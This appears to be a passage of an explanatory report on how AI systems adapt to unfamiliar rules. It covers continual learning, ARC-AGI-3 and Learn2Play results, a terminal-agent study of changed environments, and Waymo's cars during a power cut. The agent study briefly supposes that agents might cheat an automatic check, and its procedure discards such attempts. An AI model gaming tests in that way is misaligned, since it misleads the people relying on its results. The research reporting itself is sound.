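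In ten dimensions, a 120° range covers about 94% of all directions rather than two-thirds, so the gap was small. More impressively, networks trained within 45°, less than 1% of directions, already did somewhat better on the far side than the ideal Bayesian learner. However, every task was a weighted sum. The networks had learned a method for weighted sums in general, and these results do not show that they could have handled a rule of another form.

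### Rules built from parts

A learner can go beyond a fixed list of rules by building new ones from smaller pieces. If its pieces include "switch 3", "fan", "and" and "not", it can form the rule that switch 3 works only when the fan is on, even if nobody wrote that rule down. EMPA, the program that learned the 90 games by testing theories, builds its theories in a similar way.

When a system learns by composing new rules, searching for the right rule is much harder than gathering enough evidence to identify it. Suppose a rule is a string of twelve symbols, each chosen from ten. There are 10¹² possible strings, and about 40 experiments would single one out if each eliminated half of the remaining candidates. But a computer that checks a million strings per second against the results would need eleven and a half days to go through them all, or almost four months if the rule were one symbol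 longer. Trying short rules first helps if the world follows short rules. A trained network can also suggest promising candidates, but its success again depends on how much the new situation resembles its training.

As with EMPA, the parts also set a limit. If none of them can describe the fan, the system will again settle on the least bad wrong rule, but from a longer list. If the vocabulary is a full programming language, the list includes every rule a computer can follow, but a search is not guaranteed to find the right one in any given time.

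### Training a system to adapt

Meta-learning has two loops. In the inner loop, the system works on a task with its parameters fixed, so it can adapt only through its memory. In the outer loop, a training procedure adjusts the parameters to improve the system's inner-loop performance across many tasks. If the tasks differ enough, memorising solutions doesn't work well, so training favours parameters that make the system explore, remember the results and use them.

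The best-known demonstration is the Adaptive Agent, or AdA, whose behaviour Hughes and colleagues cited as open-ended only for a time. DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023), in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, trained it in XLand 2.0, a simulated three-dimensional world with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. AdA had a first-person camera view and received a reward only while its goal was satisfied. Each task had its own rules for transforming objects. For example, if a yellow sphere came near a black cube, both might vanish and a purple cube appear. Some rules were hidden, so AdA had to discover them, and a wrong combination could use up objects it needed.

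During training, AdA had one to six trials at each task, and each trial lasted 10 to 40 seconds. The world reset after every trial, but AdA kept its memory, so it could use what it learned in one trial to earn reward in the next. An automatic curriculum kept selecting tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard. Training lasted 100 billion steps, or at least a century of play at the game's normal speed.

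AdA improved with further trials on more than 80% of 1,000 new tasks from the same generator. AdA and human players also improved at similar rates on 30 tasks that the team designed by hand. Even 13 trials take less than nine minutes. The players complained of a lag in the controls, so the comparison slightly favours AdA. Training on the full 25 billion tasks gave better results than training on 200 million, especially on the harder tasks. Larger networks and longer memories also helped.

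People could solve a task called Spacer Tool, in which one object must be used as a tool to move another, but AdA could not. Such situations are extremely rare in XLand, so AdA's training had given it little practice in pushing one object with another. It had learned to find out which objects combine, and it could do that with combinations it had never met. Its tasks were new arrangements of familiar parts, the kind of variety Knight thought a finite intelligence could manage.

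Language-model agents now adapt over repeated attempts without having trained in one purpose-built world. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven recent models on text games whose hidden rules often contradict common sense. In one game, players are promoted for stealing a colleague's lunch rather than for working hard. All eleven models scored higher in later episodes than in earlier ones, although their parameters stayed fixed. Their success is hard to compare directly with AdA's because they have already learned from an enormous range of text and do not have to steer a body through a simulated room.

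### Notes, tools and temporary parameters

The agents in these games could improve because a harness, the software around the model, carried information from one episode to the next. When Li and colleagues tested two of the models with a harness that discarded everything between episodes, the improvement essentially disappeared. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, divides what a harness can hold into memory, such as past conversations and recorded facts; skills, which are programs the model can run; and protocols, which are instructions about how it should behave. In Voyager, a system covered in the survey, a language model writes code for each thing it learns to do in its environment and saves that code in a library. Because each skill is a separate program, adding a new one doesn't damage the old ones.

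External notes help with the limited length of the input, but a person or program has to decide what to write in them. Hou and colleagues warn that a summary can omit the reason for a good decision, and the system may later undo that decision as a result. Li and colleagues observed a related problem in a game about combining ingredients to make gems. After one combination failed, an agent added a rule to its instructions to avoid many others, including one that would have worked. Keeping the complete history avoids such premature conclusions, but the history eventually exceeds the model's maximum input length. Even within that limit, which now reaches a million tokens (pieces of words) or more, how well a model uses information depends on where it appears in the input.

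Test-time training stores new information in a system's parameters. The system makes a small training problem from the new material, such as predicting each next word of a long document from the words before it. It adjusts some of its parameters to do better at that problem, then answers with the adjusted network. Some methods change only a small set of "fast weights" that serve as a compressed memory of the input. Another method, TTRL, handles questions with no known answers by generating several answers to each one and rewarding the system for agreeing with the majority. This can make a system more reliable if its most common answer tends to be right. In a truly unfamiliar situation, the most common answer may be a response learned in earlier training that doesn't fit, and TTRL would then reinforce it.

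### Forgetting

The obvious way to teach a system something permanently is to keep training it, but a network trained on one task and then another can lose much of its ability at the first. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. It happens because the same parameters serve many purposes, and training on new data adjusts them without accounting for their other uses.

A trained system can learn new material with less forgetting if it rehearses a sample of old data alongside the new, if a penalty discourages changes to parameters that mattered for earlier tasks, or if engineers leave the old parameters alone and add new ones. In work that Hou and colleagues review, adding a small amount of old data and using a suitable schedule for the size of the updates allowed models of up to 10 billion parameters to learn from new text with almost no loss of performance on the old. Reinforcement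 learning tends to cause less forgetting than training on supplied answers, because the system practises on its own outputs and so tends to find a solution close to its existing behaviour.

Some apparent forgetting is recoverable. One study in the survey found that language models had become less likely to apply their knowledge to a task but had not lost the knowledge itself, and that freezing the lowest layers prevented most of the damage. Another study found that forgetting got worse with size in models of one to seven billion parameters, so making models bigger does not necessarily solve the problem.

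### Loss of plasticity

Loss of plasticity means that a network gets worse at learning anything new. It differs from forgetting, in which a network might lose its Spanish while learning Portuguese but can still learn. Dohare and colleagues investigated loss of plasticity with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. They paired the classes to create a long series of tasks, such as telling cats from houses and then stop signs from school buses. For each task, they trained the network on 1,200 images, going through them 250 times, and then tested it on 200 others. The tasks were equally difficult, so falling scores would mean that the network was losing its ability to learn.

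Early in a series of image-classification tasks, networks classified up to 88% of the test images correctly. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as, or worse than, a linear network, which can only add up weighted inputs. In another test, a network was trained on 100 classes of images, added five at a time, with all earlier classes still available. Its earlier training helped at first, but after 40 classes it did worse than networks trained from scratch, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower. In a third test, a simulated ant-like robot had to relearn walking whenever the friction of the floor changed, and it did badly after the first change. Even with constant friction, its performance collapsed after about 3 million steps.

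Inside these networks, many units (the small elements that combine inputs and pass on a result) had become inactive or duplicated one another, and the parameters had grown large. A new network starts with small random parameters, which give it a variety of units to build on, and long training uses up that variety. The remedy that Dohare and colleagues propose, continual backpropagation, puts some of it back:

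1. After each ordinary training step, the procedure estimates how much every unit contributes to the units that follow it.
2. It occasionally selects the least useful unit and gives it new random input weights.
3. It sets the unit's output weights to zero, so that the change does not disturb what the network already does.
4. It protects the new unit from replacement for a while, because a unit with no output yet would otherwise look useless.

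In the test with 100 classes, continual backpropagation replaced only about one unit every 200 updates in a layer of 512, and this eliminated the loss of plasticity. It also maintained performance over 5,000 ImageNet tasks, where a simple penalty on large parameters helped too. Dohare and colleagues conclude that the problem is "not intrinsic to deep learning", but they also hold that ordinary gradient descent, the step-by-step reduction of error, is not enough.

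Large language models were too expensive for such a study at the time. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, tested small ones, with 5 to 314 million parameters. They trained each on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens per language, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle they trained a copy on Vietnamese and measured how quickly its errors fell. Models of every size eventually became slower to learn it, the two smallest immediately after the first cycle and one with 83 million parameters only after the seventh. The onset roughly followed

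T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83

where T is the number of language blocks before the decline begins and P is the number of parameters. Doubling the size therefore delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the formula predicts a decline after about 9 trillion tokens, but such a model is more than twenty times larger than any they tested. The effect was also small compared with the collapse in Dohare's networks, and the 314-million-parameter model spent many cycles getting better at learning Vietnamese before it got worse.

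Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues call the loss a "fundamental and extremely general property of neural network training", and they found it even when they trained three of the smaller models on all eight languages mixed together. This claim can be reconciled with the earlier conclusion, which Hernandez-Garcia co-wrote, if "neural network training" means standard training. The newer experiments included one half of the earlier remedy, a common penalty on large parameters, which is evidently not always sufficient on its own. They did not include the other half, the replacement of idle units, and nobody yet knows whether it would work as well in large language models.

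Continual learning is still unsolved in 2026, but Hou and colleagues describe a shift in the research from preventing forgetting inside one network to deciding which information belongs in the parameters, in external memory or in the input. They expect progress from longer inputs alone to reach a limit. Parameters provide the most stable recall, but storing new information in them takes the most resources.

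### Limits of freezing and limits of learning

A system with frozen parameters must keep whatever it discovers in its input or in outside storage, and an unchanging network must interpret it. This is a serious handicap for skills that are hard to put into words. Hou and colleagues note that written summaries of experience work poorly outside fields such as programming, where most of what matters is already text. But a frozen system can still handle tasks it was not trained on, as the experiments with weighted sums and AdA both show. Similarly, a computer's processor never changes, yet it can run programs that nobody had written when it was made. The limit therefore applies to one method of training, and better memory or brief updates to the parameters can relax it.

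Systems that keep training can forget what they learned earlier and lose plasticity, the ability to learn new things. These problems also seem to come from particular training methods, because changing the method has reduced or removed them in smaller networks. They matter more than they would in an unchanging world, because an agent much smaller than its world could never store everything in advance and would have to keep adapting.

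The limits in the lamp example apply whether or not any parameters are frozen. A learner cannot arrive at a rule it cannot express, and a richer vocabulary makes the search for a rule longer. This is true of people as well as programs, though people may start with a better vocabulary or extend it more easily. AdA probably had trouble with the spacer tool because it lacked enough training tasks with tools. More such tasks would presumably have taught it to use one, but its designers would still have had to know that tools were missing.

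## How well do current systems learn unfamiliar rules?

François Chollet's 2019 paper, which grades generalisation by its reach, also defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce skill by giving a program enormous amounts of practice or by writing their own knowledge into it. If a program beats every human at Go after millions of games, we can't tell from its victories how long it would need to learn another game. If two learners start with the same knowledge and reach the same level, Chollet counts the one that needed less experience as the more intelligent.

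He designed the ARC-AGI test to measure this. In the first version, from 2019, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as "fill in every closed shape", and apply it to a new grid. Every task has its own rule, and the rules draw only on core knowledge such as objects and simple geometry. People need about 30 seconds per task, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit that Chollet co-founded to run the tests. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, keeps the format but requires several steps of reasoning, and people need about five minutes per task.

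Language models did badly on the first version for years. In a statement quoted by Willison (2024), Chollet recalls that the score rose only from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's new model o3 reached 75.7%, and 87.5% with far more computing power. OpenAI had trained o3 on the test's public practice tasks, but the foundation attributes the jump mainly to a new method, in which the model reasons at length before it answers. Models that skip this step still did poorly in March 2026, so this one change of method had raised scores much more than years of making models larger. On ARC-AGI-2, the best commercial model had reached 37.6% by late 2025, according to ARC Prize.

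The foundation believes that training on similar tasks explains part of these gains. A developer can have a model invent and solve tasks in the style of the test, check the answers automatically, and then train the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers. After millions of such tasks, little in the real test is new to the model. The foundation saw a sign of this when testing Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. Models receive ARC tasks as grids of digits, each standing for a colour. The prompt mentioned neither the name of the test nor the colour code, but the model's reasoning correctly matched 3 to green and 6 to magenta. The model had presumably encountered a lot of ARC material in training.

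### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grid puzzles with 135 small video games. On each turn, the player receives a picture of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours and responds with one action, which can be one of five keys, an undo or a click on a cell, depending on the game. Nobody tells the player what the keys do, what the objects are or how to win. The instructions for models say only that they are playing a game, that their goal is to win, and how to send a move. The game waits for each move, so quick reactions don't help. Each game has several levels, starting with an easy one that introduces the basic rules. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones.

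The designers avoided letters, numbers, pictures of real things and conventions such as green for "go". They also tried to make the games unlike existing video games and unlike each other. To check for similarity, they compared the length of a single program that solves two of the games with the combined length of two separate programs. If the single program was less than half as long, the games were probably too similar. They wanted random play to win less than once in 10,000 attempts, except on the easy first levels. They published 25 of the games and kept 110 private. The private games are harder and share few rules with the public ones. Half of the private games form the "semi-private" set, which the foundation uses to test commercial models.

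Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and the foundation considered it for the test only if at least two of them completed every level. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two of the ten people solved each game, not that a typical person would solve them all. Successful attempts took a median of 8.1 minutes.

The foundation ranks the people who completed a level by the number of actions they took, and the person in the middle sets the baseline h. If a system completes the same level in a actions, its score for the level is

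(h / a)²

A system that takes 20 actions where the baseline is 10 earns 25%, and one that takes 100 earns 1%. In practice, the foundation saves money by stopping a system once it has used five times the human number of actions, so the 100-action run would earn nothing. Credit for beating the baseline is capped, and later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so a system that completes only the first three levels can earn at most 6/15, or 40%.

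Squaring produces lower scores than a simple count of solved levels would. A player who won every level with twice the baseline number of actions would score only 25%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's game records that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI had an interest in making its models look better by comparison, but its estimate is closer to a typical person's performance than the 100% usually shown beside the models' scores.

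The penalty for extra actions is meant to separate learning from searching. The winning entry in a 2025 preview competition used a small neural network to predict which actions would change the picture, and it scored 12.58% on three hidden games. The winner and the runner-up both tried as many promising actions as possible, aiming to win by chance.

### The scores in 2026

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and OpenAI produced all the best results in the first six months.

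| Month | Model | Harness | Score on the semi-private games |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

The last two rows come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which reports both as records. They involve the same model and games but different harnesses. The standard harness carries forward only the notes a model keeps. OpenAI says that when GPT-5.6 Sol used this harness, its private reasoning was discarded after every action, and the oldest part of the play history was dropped once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. The model could still see its recent moves and brief comments on them, but not the reasoning behind them. The other harness, the Provider Adapter,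 preserves the reasoning between moves in a form that outsiders cannot read, and condenses long histories instead of cutting them off.

OpenAI had already measured the effect of these two features on the public games. With the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3%. When it could keep its reasoning and a condensed history, it scored 38.3% and produced about a sixth as much text. Astra's results show that a model needs much more reasoning effort when it cannot keep its earlier reasoning. With the standard harness, its score rose from 38.6% at medium reasoning effort to 62.7% at the maximum. With the adapter, it scored 98.4% at medium effort, and The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports 96.7% even with the effort set to "none".

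So a shortage of memory caused part of the earlier failure, but memory does not explain all of the improvement, because Astra scored eight times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol with the standard harness. Even with better memory, Sol scored only 38.3% on the easier public games, while Astra with similar features solved almost everything in the harder private set.

Commentators disagree about whether the adapter makes the higher score less meaningful. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* calls it proprietary software that rival developers cannot use, while The Next Web points out that it relies on documented features available to anyone building on OpenAI's models. Whether a harness contains human knowledge about the games matters more to the question of novelty. Keeping a model's reasoning and condensing its history are general functions that OpenAI also uses in its ordinary products,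 and they give the model no hints about what a coloured block might do.

Before the release of ARC-AGI-3, researchers at Duke University built a harness for its games while they had access to only three of the public ones. The harness let a model write small programs to search the record of its own moves. The foundation then tried it on the other public games with Claude Opus 4.6. In a variant of one game, the model scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. In another game, it scored 0% both ways. Neither game was among the original three, so the strategy worked on one unfamiliar game and not on another. The foundation, however, concludes that success with such a harness on games its builders have seen does not carry over to unseen ones. The 97.1% score also shows that Opus 4.6 could read the pictures and use the controls well enough to win, so its 0% without the harness was not simply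 a problem with perception. According to The Next Web, a harness from the chip maker Nvidia later enabled Claude Opus 5 to clear every level.

ARC Prize also reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. Live Science reports an average saving of 51.7% per level. By the foundation's measure, Astra learned these games more efficiently than most of the people who tried them. That measure counts only actions, so a system can reason for any length of time between moves without penalty. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or roughly $340 for each of the 55 games. The human testers were paid $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved, which comes to about $20 per game at most. Chollet's definition concerns how much experience a learner needs, so comparing actions is fair on those terms, but humans are still preferable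 if money or energy also matters.

### How the earlier models failed

In spring 2026, ARC Prize studied why models were still scoring below 1%. Its report, *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, covers 160 runs of the public games by one model from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. The researchers wrote out a correct strategy for each game, had AI coding agents compare it with the model's written reasoning, and checked the findings by hand.

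Most often, a model identified what an action did but not how the game worked. In one game, the player has to turn a container and then dip it in paint to reproduce a target picture. Opus 4.7 had identified the key that turned the container by its fourth move, and had observed another key pour or dip paint by its sixth. It never combined the two facts into a plan, and it scored 0%.

The models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 identified a game about combinations of keys as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks. Elsewhere the models misidentified games as Tetris, Frogger, Pong and several others, and wasted moves testing rules from those games. People make a similar mistake in the water-jar problems when they apply a practised method that no longer fits.

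Winning a level could reinforce a model's misunderstanding of the rules. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of one game in 37 actions on the mistaken theory that a click teleported its character. The mistake didn't matter on that level, but the second level required the player to match shapes and push them. Opus treated its earlier win as confirmation, settled on the theory that it should click each target to fill it, and never recovered.

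The two models tended to fail in different ways. Opus 4.7 quickly settled on a theory, often a false one, and acted on it confidently. GPT-5.5 considered more possibilities but struggled to commit to one. In a game based on mirrored movement, GPT-5.5 identified the mirroring but then went back to considering whether the game was Tetris or Tower of Hanoi.

These could be failures of reasoning, but OpenAI's later work suggests that the harness contributed. A model that loses its reasoning after every move has to interpret the game again each time, so it might switch between theories, as GPT-5.5 did. The harness is a less convincing explanation for Opus 4.7, which held on to its theories too firmly. GPT-5.5 did not reveal its reasoning in the normal test, so the foundation used a special mode that prompted it to describe its reasoning. Its behaviour in that mode may not exactly match its behaviour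 in the scored runs.

Later models seem to have overcome much of this. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes how Claude Opus 5 translated games into algebraic notation, worked out equations for reflections and solved five games that no model had solved before. ARC Prize observed that Astra wrote a game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand to track objects and plan its moves. This looks similar to EMPA, the program that learned the 90 games by testing explicit theories, but researchers gave EMPA a language for its theories, while Astra devised its own notation during play.

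### Rules that contradict common sense

The rules of ARC-AGI-3 are unfamiliar, but they fit basic human expectations about objects and movement. Learn2Play Bench, which Li and colleagues published in October 2026, has 20 text games whose rules often don't fit basic human expectations. They include the office game in which stealing lunch leads to promotion, and one in which the player picks dishes for a king and has to infer his tastes from what he refuses. Players know the goal and can see a list of permitted actions, but the rules are hidden. They play the five hardest games, which account for half of the total score, ten times each and the others five times each. Because the games are entirely in text, a model cannot fail by misreading a picture.

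Li and colleagues report two main scores, both of which they normalise so that they can average results across games. The peak is a player's best result in any episode of a game, and the mean is the player's average result over all episodes of that game.

| Player | Peak | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Best human record in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 |
| Best three human records in each game | 79.1 | 50.1 |
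| Best five human records in each game | 75.1 | 47.1 |
| Claude Opus 5, with Anthropic's own harness | 81.8 | 62.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with a common harness | 80.1 | 61.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra, with a common harness | 76.2 | 56.1 |
| GPT-5 Mini, with a common harness | 34.0 | 22.3 |

Between 21 and 30 students played each game, and Li and colleagues selected the records with the highest peaks. The "best human" could therefore combine twenty different people, each at their best game. A model's peak is an average over three separate attempts at each game, which favours the model much less. Even the average of the best five human records is below the peaks of Opus 5.5 and Astra, so most of the students probably did worse than these models. However, selecting players by their peak may leave out the most consistent ones, so the human means in the table could be lower than those of the steadiest players.

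The best human players achieved better peak results than any model, and Li and colleagues think this is because they explored more. Successive attempts at the same game were less similar in the top three human records, which averaged 0.54 on a similarity scale, than in the agents' attempts, which averaged 0.66. After a bad episode, people set a new personal best in the next one 33% of the time, compared with 22% for the agents. Selecting the top human records could also explain some of this difference, since a player who happens to try something unusual and succeed is more likely to be among them.

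Logs from individual games support the explanation. In the gem-making game, Claude Opus 5 failed several times to produce more valuable gems, concluded that it was impossible and kept repeating recipes it already knew. Once agents had a partly successful strategy, they had something to lose by experimenting, and they often stopped looking for a better one. In a game that rewarded patient calculation, however, some people tested less in later episodes or stopped testing, while successful agents wrote programs to infer the hidden rules and checked the predictions.

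Knowing the rules was not always enough to play well. In a game about a haunted inn, Opus 5 correctly stated which guests could not stay in which rooms, but it gave early guests any room that suited them and had no safe room left for a later guest. In the next episode, it reserved rooms for the guests with the fewest options.

How an agent stores its experience also affected the results, but no method was best for every model. With Kimi K3, adding the complete records of earlier episodes to the input produced a peak of 63.3. Four methods that condensed the experience into lessons, procedures or revised instructions peaked between 56.1 and 62.4. Li and colleagues attribute the lower peaks to premature conclusions in the summaries. With Claude Opus 5, however, full records peaked at 60.9, while two of the condensing methods reached 64.8 and 66.1. A coding harness that let the model decide when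 to review its earlier results beat all of these methods with both models. Models did better still with harnesses from their own developers. GPT-5.6 Sol's peak rose from 57.0 to 74.3 with OpenAI's harness.

In half of the games, the characters, objects or layout changed between episodes but the underlying rule stayed the same. This tested whether an agent had learned the rule or only memorised successful moves. Li and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5 improved by an average of 4.90 points per episode in these games without the changes, but by only 2.23 with them. The stronger Claude Opus 5 improved by 4.10 and 3.51 points respectively. In the office game, Opus 5 applied what it had learned about one boss to the next, while Sonnet 5 tested every new boss's preferences from the beginning.

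### What the rise refutes

In March 2026, the foundation wrote that even the latest reasoning models had limited ability in new domains, because their reasoning depended on knowledge they already had. Within six months, a trained model could work out the rules and goal of almost every game in the private set, usually with fewer actions than people needed. This result refutes the claim that learned systems cannot discover unfamiliar rules by experiment, or need vastly more trial and error than humans to do so, but it does not rule out an intrinsic limit beyond these games.

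It is less clear how new the games were to Astra. Their solutions were private, so memorising them cannot explain the result. But 25 public examples had been available for more than five months, and developers could have trained on thousands of games in the same style, as the foundation suspects they did for the earlier tests. In that case, Astra's success would be more like that of AdA, which handled new combinations of the kinds of rule it had practised. That would still be real learning, but over a narrower range. In Chollet's terms, the private games were new to the system, but its developers already knew the general type. The Learn2Play games are a partial check because they are newer and have a different format. Astra learned there too, though it was far less dominant.

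Both sets of games also omit much of what makes open-ended environments difficult. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a critique published before ARC-AGI-3, argues that the original grid puzzles are a very specific kind of problem because each must have a single correct solution.

ARC-AGI-3 is looser, since a player can win a level by more than one route, but ARC Prize describes the games as deterministic, with closed-ended rules and goals. ARC Prize also does not claim that Astra has reached artificial general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to learn any human skill as efficiently as a human.

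The test also excludes situations that defeat nearly everyone, because the foundation kept only games that at least two out of ten people had completed. Unlike the crew of Flight 232 when they began experimenting with the throttles, players can safely assume that a solution exists, that it takes minutes to find and that a failed attempt uses up only a few moves.

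## What happens when a familiar setting changes?

A player who opens an unfamiliar game knows it is unfamiliar and starts by experimenting. When a routine job changes but looks the same, the person doing it starts with the method that worked last time and discovers the change only when that method fails. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested language models in this position. The models were terminal agents, which do jobs on a computer by typing commands and reading the output.

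### Breaking one assumption

Suppose an agent has to process some data and save the result. It may save the file in a folder called /workspace because it assumes that it can write there, although the instructions never said so. The researchers make the folder read-only without telling the agent or changing the instructions or the automatic check of the result. The agent's usual commands now fail, but it can still finish the job, for instance by restoring write access to the folder.

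The researchers produced such changes with a procedure called AGNI, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 does most of the work:

1. GPT-5.5 attempts the original task eight times. AGNI drops the task if every attempt fails.
2. GPT-5.5 studies these attempts and lists what they took for granted about the computer.
3. It proposes changes that would make one of these assumptions false. A change can affect what the agent observes, how it can act, what it is allowed to do, or how the computer responds.
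4. It builds the changed computer and writes a new solution. AGNI keeps the change only if the old solution now fails and the new one works.
5. GPT-5.5 attempts the changed task eight times. At least one attempt must succeed, and the successful ones must have dealt with the change instead of cheating the automatic check.

Let P_base be the percentage of attempts that succeed on the original tasks and P_novel the percentage on the changed ones. Let P_disc be the percentage on the changed tasks when the instructions state exactly what has changed, but not what to do about it. Then

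adaptation gap = P_base − P_novel

share recovered by disclosure = (P_disc − P_novel) / (P_base − P_novel)

If a model succeeds on 90% of the original tasks, 60% of the changed ones and 80% of the changed ones with disclosure, its gap is 30 points and disclosure recovers two-thirds of it.

Singh and colleagues tested seven models with the same harness and five attempts per task. The largest of their three test sets has 140 pairs of tasks.

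| Model | Original tasks (%) | Changed tasks (%) | Adaptation gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 | 74.5 | 22.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 | 61.9 | 32.6 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 | 74.7 | 18.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 | 74.2 | 15.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 | 29.4 | 49.2 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 | 35.5 | 36.4 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 | 23.6 | 40.9 |
| Average | 84.1 | 53.4 | 30.7 |

On the other two sets, the average fell from 63.6% to 37.6% and from 56.2% to 39.8%. These drops are smaller in percentage points, partly because the models had fewer successes to lose. The models lost 37% of their original successes on the largest set, 41% on the second and 29% on the third.

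A model's score on the original tasks did not reliably predict how well it handled the changed ones. GPT-5.4-mini did slightly better than Kimi-2.6 before the change and almost 13 points worse after it. GPT-OSS-120B beat Grok-4.20 on the original tasks but lost to it on the changed ones. A developer who chose between these models by an ordinary test score could easily pick the one that performs worse when the tasks change.

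The averages don't estimate how often an agent will fail when real software changes, because the researchers chose test pairs to cover a range of difficulty and aimed every change at an assumption they already knew mattered. The use of GPT-5.5 also affects the comparison in two opposite ways. The changes target its own strategies, but it had to be able to solve every changed task. Still, the changes did affect the other models. In at least 90% of attempts on each set, the agent ran into the changed part of the computer, and very few attempts succeeded by avoiding it.

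### From noticing to changing course

Telling the models what had changed recovered 71.7% of the gap on average, and between 59.2% and 82.1% for individual models. According to records of their attempts, the models often noticed the change. GPT-5.5 recognised that something was different in 80.6% of its attempts, identified the cause in 78.5% and revised its strategy in 77.5%. Grok-4.20 recognised a difference almost as often, in 80.0% of its attempts, but identified the cause in only 55.3% and revised its strategy in 47.1%.

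So most of the difference between these two models arose after they had noticed the problem. This also suggests why disclosure helps so much. An error message shows only that a command has failed, which could have many causes, whereas the disclosed instructions state the cause. The models that coped badly repeated failed commands more often and added less than one turn on average when the task changed, while the three that coped best added between 1.4 and 2.2. GPT-5.5 labelled these stages, including those in its own attempts, so the percentages for each stage deserve less trust than the success rates, which come from automatic checks.

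More reasoning helped some models. When GPT-5.4-mini moved from low to high reasoning effort, its success on the changed tasks rose from 41.5% to 61.9% and its gap shrank by 11 points. Kimi-2.6 did best at medium effort and worse at high effort.

The study's main text gives no results for people. A human administrator would presumably also try the usual command first, and the water-jar experiments suggest that some would keep trying it. Without a human score on the same tasks, a 30-point gap can't show that the models adapt worse than people do.

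### Practice with change

Singh and colleagues then tested whether training could narrow the gap. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 8,000 terminal tasks each. Most copies learned through GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that rewards an attempt for doing better than other attempts at the same task. For some copies, half of the tasks had a changed environment. None of the test tasks appeared in training.

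| Training | Original tasks (%) | Changed tasks (%) | Adaptation gap (points) | Changed as a share of original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 36.3 | 7.1 | 29.2 | 20% |
| Ordinary tasks, GRPO | 56.9 | 11.1 | 45.8 | 20% |
| Ordinary tasks, ECHO | 68.7 | 26.3 | 42.4 | 38% |
| Half changed, based on different tasks | 56.2 | 27.6 | 28.6 | 49% |
| Half changed, each paired with its original | 59.8 | 29.5 | 30.4 | 49% |
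| Paired tasks, with stated intentions | 64.3 | 37.9 | 26.4 | 59% |

In the last row, the model had to label each action with one of five intentions: execute, inspect, diagnose, revise or verify. Requiring these labels only at test time raised the success of the model trained on paired tasks from 29.5% to 32.6% on changed tasks. Training with the labels raised success to 37.9%. Extra rewards for particular patterns of labels added less than one point at best, and one version cut success to 25.1%.

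Ordinary GRPO training widened the gap between success on original and changed tasks from 29 to 46 points, but the model improved on both. Its success rate on changed tasks stayed at about a fifth of its rate on the originals, so it became more competent but no more adaptable. Replacing half of the practice tasks with changed ones more than doubled success on unseen changed tasks, with the same network, method and number of tasks. Much of the weakness therefore came from a lack of suitable practice.

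ECHO, another training method, reached 26.3% without training on any changed environments, close to what GRPO achieved with them. A better training method can thus produce some of the same improvement in adaptation as training on deliberately broken environments.

It is less certain how far the improvement extends. The same procedure generated the changes for training and for the largest test set, so the model may have learned to handle the kinds of surprise that AGNI tends to produce. On tasks from another source, training on changed environments raised success only from 2.7% to 4.1% or 5.0%. The researchers call what they measured a bounded form of adaptation. They did not test several changes at once, very long tasks or open-ended use, and they warn that using language models to build and judge the tasks may have introduced biases. Computing costs also limited them to a few models and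 training methods.

### What the power cut did to Waymo's fleet

Like a folder, a road can change without notice, but a car can't always undo a mistake and try again. During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, some of Waymo's cars blocked streets while they waited for a human to confirm that they could cross junctions where the traffic lights were out. Waymo (2026) gave a more detailed account to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses its passenger service.

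Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. Some signals were dark from noon, and for about five hours the cars had no notable trouble with them. At around 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above usual, and staff took longer to answer. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm. Over the eleven hours, its cars made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and counted as needing outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as general congestion.

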